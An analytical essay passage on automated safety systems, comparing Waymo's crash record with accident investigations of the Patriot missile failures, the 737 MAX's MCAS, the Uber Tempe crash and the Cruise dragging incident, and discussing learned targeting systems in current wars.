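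A rule against entering a closed lane is easy to write but hard to apply, because the system must recognise the closure from cones, signs and parked trucks, which may be laid out differently every night. It is unclear from the incidents whether Waymo's validation layer lacked the right rule or failed to detect the closures, but the second would fit the general weakness of rules that depend on learned perception.

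Waymo has also had to recall its software. Cummings describes one recall of the whole fleet after cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Nobody was hurt. Carscoops reported in November 2026 that the company had issued two more safety recalls on the same day, one of them for a fault it could not yet fix.

### Frequent errors in a safer car

Waymo's cars brake unnecessarily, hit poles and misread construction zones, but they injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A high error rate in one component is therefore weak evidence that the whole system is dangerous. The effect of an error depends on how long it lasts, how fast the car is moving and whether anything else can correct it.

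Waymo's figures by crash type illustrate how its cars' advantages over human drivers outweigh many smaller mistakes. The cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes that caused injury, compared with 72 expected from human drivers, so failures to detect a pole or gate rarely hurt anyone. The largest reduction in number was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of the expected 404. Human drivers run red lights and misjudge gaps, whereas Waymo's sensors cover every direction at once and its software does not get tired or drunk.

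The result weakens Cummings's argument that generative AI's error rates alone disqualify it from use in weapons. But it doesn't show that a weapon with a high error rate would be safe, because targeting mistakes may be harder to correct and more likely to kill.

Waymo's cars also fall far short of the standard for aircraft. At an average speed of 25 miles an hour, their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths is about 280 times the FAA's hourly limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. However, the two rates measure different things, and other drivers may have caused some of the crashes.

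### Did the rules make the difference?

Waymo's record can't show how much its explicit checks contribute, because no company has operated the same fleet with and without them. The cars also have lidar, detailed maps and remote support, and they follow speed limits. Any of these could account for much of the improvement.

Comparing Waymo with a company that uses fewer checks would not isolate the effect of the checks either, since the sensors, cities and speeds would differ. Nobody outside the companies can currently make that comparison, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

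A better test would be for Waymo to publish how often the validation layer rejects a path, and to simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. This would measure the layer separately from the rest of the car without disabling a safety system on public roads, though the results would depend on the simulator.

### How roads differ from battlefields

Other road users make mistakes, but they seldom try to deceive a robotaxi. An enemy who learned that a weapon's vision system misread construction cones would put out as many cones as possible. Failures that are rare in ordinary driving could then occur every day, so a good average safety record in peacetime would give little assurance that the system would be reliable in war.

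Unlike a missile in flight, a self-driving car can also usually slow down or stop when its software cannot handle a situation, though stopping is more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. Cummings adds that weapons move too fast for people to supervise them effectively, which would rule out the kind of remote help that robotaxis rely on.

Military strikes also leave less reliable evidence than road crashes. Police, hospitals and insurers record who was hurt in a crash, and US law requires robotaxi companies to report crashes. Cummings notes that armed forces do not openly share the failures of their AI systems. Even with full access to military records, investigators may be unable to reach the site of a strike or establish whether the dead were fighters, so nobody could calculate an error rate as reliable as Waymo's crash rate.

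## Accident investigations

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct a single failure to within a fraction of a second, even when nobody can calculate a failure rate. The best documented cases involve machines that followed written rules, either alone or combined with perception software. In most of these cases, the machine applied its rules exactly as written.

### Dhahran, 1991: a rounding error

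On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery covering the area never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the software calculated where the missile should appear next and processed only the signals from that window, the "range gate". The calculation needed the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimals. The computer's 24-bit registers cut it off, which made it too small by about 0.0000000954. The battery had been running for about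 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its time was wrong by

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travelling at 3,750 miles an hour, the speed GAO gives, covers about 575 metres in that time. But GAO's table gives a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of 2,000 m/s. On either figure, the missile was far outside the window. Patriot lost its target once the window had shifted by half its width. That took about 20 hours, and this battery had run five times as long.

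In *SIAM News* in 1992, the mathematician Robert Skeel explained that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to only some parts of the software. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the steady clock error did not cancel out as it should have.

This fault was deterministic, and anyone with the code could have predicted it with simple arithmetic. On 11 February, the Army received a warning in Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, and did not work out when the error would become disabling. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran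 on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against aircraft and to move every few hours. The Army used it outside those conditions, where a rounding error that would have been harmless became fatal. Even a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers. In a separate review later in 1992, GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot's engagements during the war.

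### Iraq, 2003: friendly aircraft that matched the rules

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it returned to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

Patriot's software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic "friend or foe" query. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were based on the many types available worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's flight profile met these broad criteria as the aircraft began its descent. Its transponder did not answer the query, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery's screen showed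 an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The software counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, which is weak evidence because transponders can break. A single power fault therefore both removed the Tornado's protection and helped it match the hostile profile. The battery also had no backup, because it had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

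In early April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the software had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that operational tests had already revealed such misclassifications, but developers had not fully fixed them and crews did not learn about them in training. The prevailing culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Hawley describes the result as automation bias, but traces it mainly to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

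US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two errors also amount to one in about 20,000 sorties. The rates differ so much because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control. Patriot's largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks, but only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas it was defending. The Board judged that Patriot had certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth. More human control would therefore be a disadvantage in a war with more missiles, when a crew might have to make several such decisions in the same minute.

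### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air (a high angle of attack). Boeing added a rule-based function called MCAS to counter this. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

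On 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in its final report that a repair shop had probably misaligned the sensor and that the airline's mechanics had not caught the error when they installed it. Acting on the false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

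Each MCAS activation could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. About 4.7 degrees of nose-down movement was available, so two uncorrected activations could use up all of it. An earlier version could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees and required a high g-force before it acted. Boeing removed the g-force requirement when it extended MCAS to low-speed flight.

The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic should have prevented MCAS from relying on a single sensor. But Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, and that rating allowed a single sensor. The rating depended on an untested assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, even though Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

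The previous day's flight shows how much depended on the crew. The same aircraft had the same fault, but the pilots, helped by a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, switched off power to the tail's motor and landed safely. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used those switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail's manual wheel. Someone restored the power, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died. Ethiopian and American investigators still disagree about whether an electrical fault or a bird strike caused the false reading.

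Boeing corrected MCAS by adding more rules. The system now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and its input is limited so that pilots can overcome it with the control column. MCAS needed the kind of limits that engineers put around learned controllers, even though it is a conventional function.

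### Tempe, 2018: a tracker that forgot

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sequence runs as follows:

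| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
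| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The perception software detected her throughout but never labelled her a pedestrian. The prediction failed because a rule made the software stop using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, two positions recorded a second apart are enough to show that a person is crossing the road, but speed cannot be calculated from a single position. The design also did not consider pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

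Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough distance to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

When the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, a second rule, for emergencies, delayed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and waited for the human operator to act. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator received no warning when the delay began. A third rule allowed maximum braking only if the car could still avoid the collision, so when the delay ended, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg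 at 39 miles an hour.

NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor management of safety as a contributing factor. The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

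Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was testing its own product. They still suggest that leaving the simpler braking system on could well have saved her life.

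Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times before the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong fallback

The most detailed account of the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service comes from reports commissioned by the company and its owner, General Motors. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports.

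On 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street against the signal and stopped in the lane beside a Cruise robotaxi. A Nissan in that lane hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which struck her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked each path only for conflicts with the robotaxi's route, not with the other path.

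Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane, but it sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before contact. A human driver who reacted only once she landed would probably have done no better, since drivers typically need about 1.5 seconds to respond even to an obvious hazard. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent cites response times of 2 to 3 seconds for unexpected hazards at night, so it is uncertain whether an attentive driver would have avoided her.

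The robotaxi ran over the woman and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, because its collision detector had wrongly registered a side impact. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. A camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

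Exponent found no hardware or software failure, although an error in the car's map contributed to the decision to move. Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, and city officials had complained that stopped Cruise cars blocked traffic and emergency crews. But it was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away. Koopman argues that the car should have needed remote staff's permission to move. The staff connected when it was already pulling over. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

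Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up while the woman was crossing its lane. It did so because a learned model predicted she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to protect the person. Koopman reads this as a duty to slow down, but the wording is open to interpretation, and a programmer would have to choose one reading.

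### Learned systems in current wars

Public evidence about learned systems in weapons is far weaker. The clearest recent case is a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, which killed three civilians in July 2026. Help Net Security's opinion column *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) summarises reporting by *The New York Times* that Ukrainian investigators and outside experts found an Nvidia chip and an onboard AI system in the wreckage, but no parts for remote piloting. People had programmed the drone to fly to the area, and the software reportedly chose what to hit.

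If that account is right, a learned system was involved in killing civilians. The drone may have mistaken the petrol station for something else, which would be a machine error, or its operators may have wanted it to attack petrol stations, which would be a human decision and possibly a war crime. To establish which happened, investigators would need the drone's target list, stored images and orders, which the wreckage alone may not contain.

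In 2024 the magazine *+972* cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that the military's Lavender system marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, that about 10% of its selections were wrong, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds checking one. The Israeli military disputed this and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, the classifier made errors and people decided to accept them, but their testimony describes a general practice and does not trace a particular death to a particular output.

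In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross says that AI creates targets faster and that forces then attack them sooner. The organisation worries that people may lose control as a result. This danger is plausible, and there is a precedent in the Patriot crew, who had only one minute to decide whether to fire. But neither the Gaza reports nor the account of the drone strike provides evidence comparable to the NTSB's record of the Tempe crash.

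### From one accident to a rate

Accident reports are strong evidence of how a system failed, but weaker when records are missing. The NTSB could identify the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions because the car had recorded every label it gave her. The Patriots in Saudi Arabia had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to attach external ones because they feared the devices might shut the system down. For the 2003 Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board warned that the data were often too sparse to establish exact causes.

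Companies can also control what investigators learn. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but did not point out the dragging.

A report on one accident provides very little evidence of how often such accidents happen. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One event in five million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the aircraft. The estimate required assumptions about sensor faults, pilots and future flying hours that no crash investigation could supply.

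Prevented accidents are even harder to count. The Tornado inquiry did not have to weigh the lives that Patriot's rules had saved, and most successful interventions by a guard are never investigated. Most well-documented cases involve rule-based systems, partly because armed forces and airlines have used them for decades. A list of their failures therefore can't show that learned systems would have done better.

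Such a list can show where to look for faults. The table sorts each accident by its contributing causes. The categories overlap, and investigators did not use them, so some entries are a matter of judgement. An unsuitable specification contributed to every accident, which is consistent with the British study of control-system incidents. Arithmetic errors contributed only to the Dhahran accident.

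| Case | Specification | Input | Arithmetic | Interface with people | Handover between components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Designed for a few hours of running at a time | – | Rounded conversion of clock time | Warning gave no time limit | Accurate and inaccurate times mixed in one program |
| Patriot, 2003 (Tornado) | Missile criteria too broad | No transponder reply | – | About a minute to decide; training to trust the software | Battery lacked data links to its headquarters |
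| 737 MAX | One sensor; repeated activation | False angle of attack | – | MCAS missing from manuals; pilots expected to respond within seconds | Manual wheel too stiff after pilots cut the power |
| Uber, 2018 | No jaywalkers; history dropped when a label changed | Changing labels | – | Distracted operator; no alert when the delay began | Volvo's braking switched off; one-second wait for the operator |
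| Cruise, 2023 | Pull-over allowed after losing track of a pedestrian | Run-over registered as a side impact | – | Remote staff connected too late | Pull-over relied on the collision detector's error |
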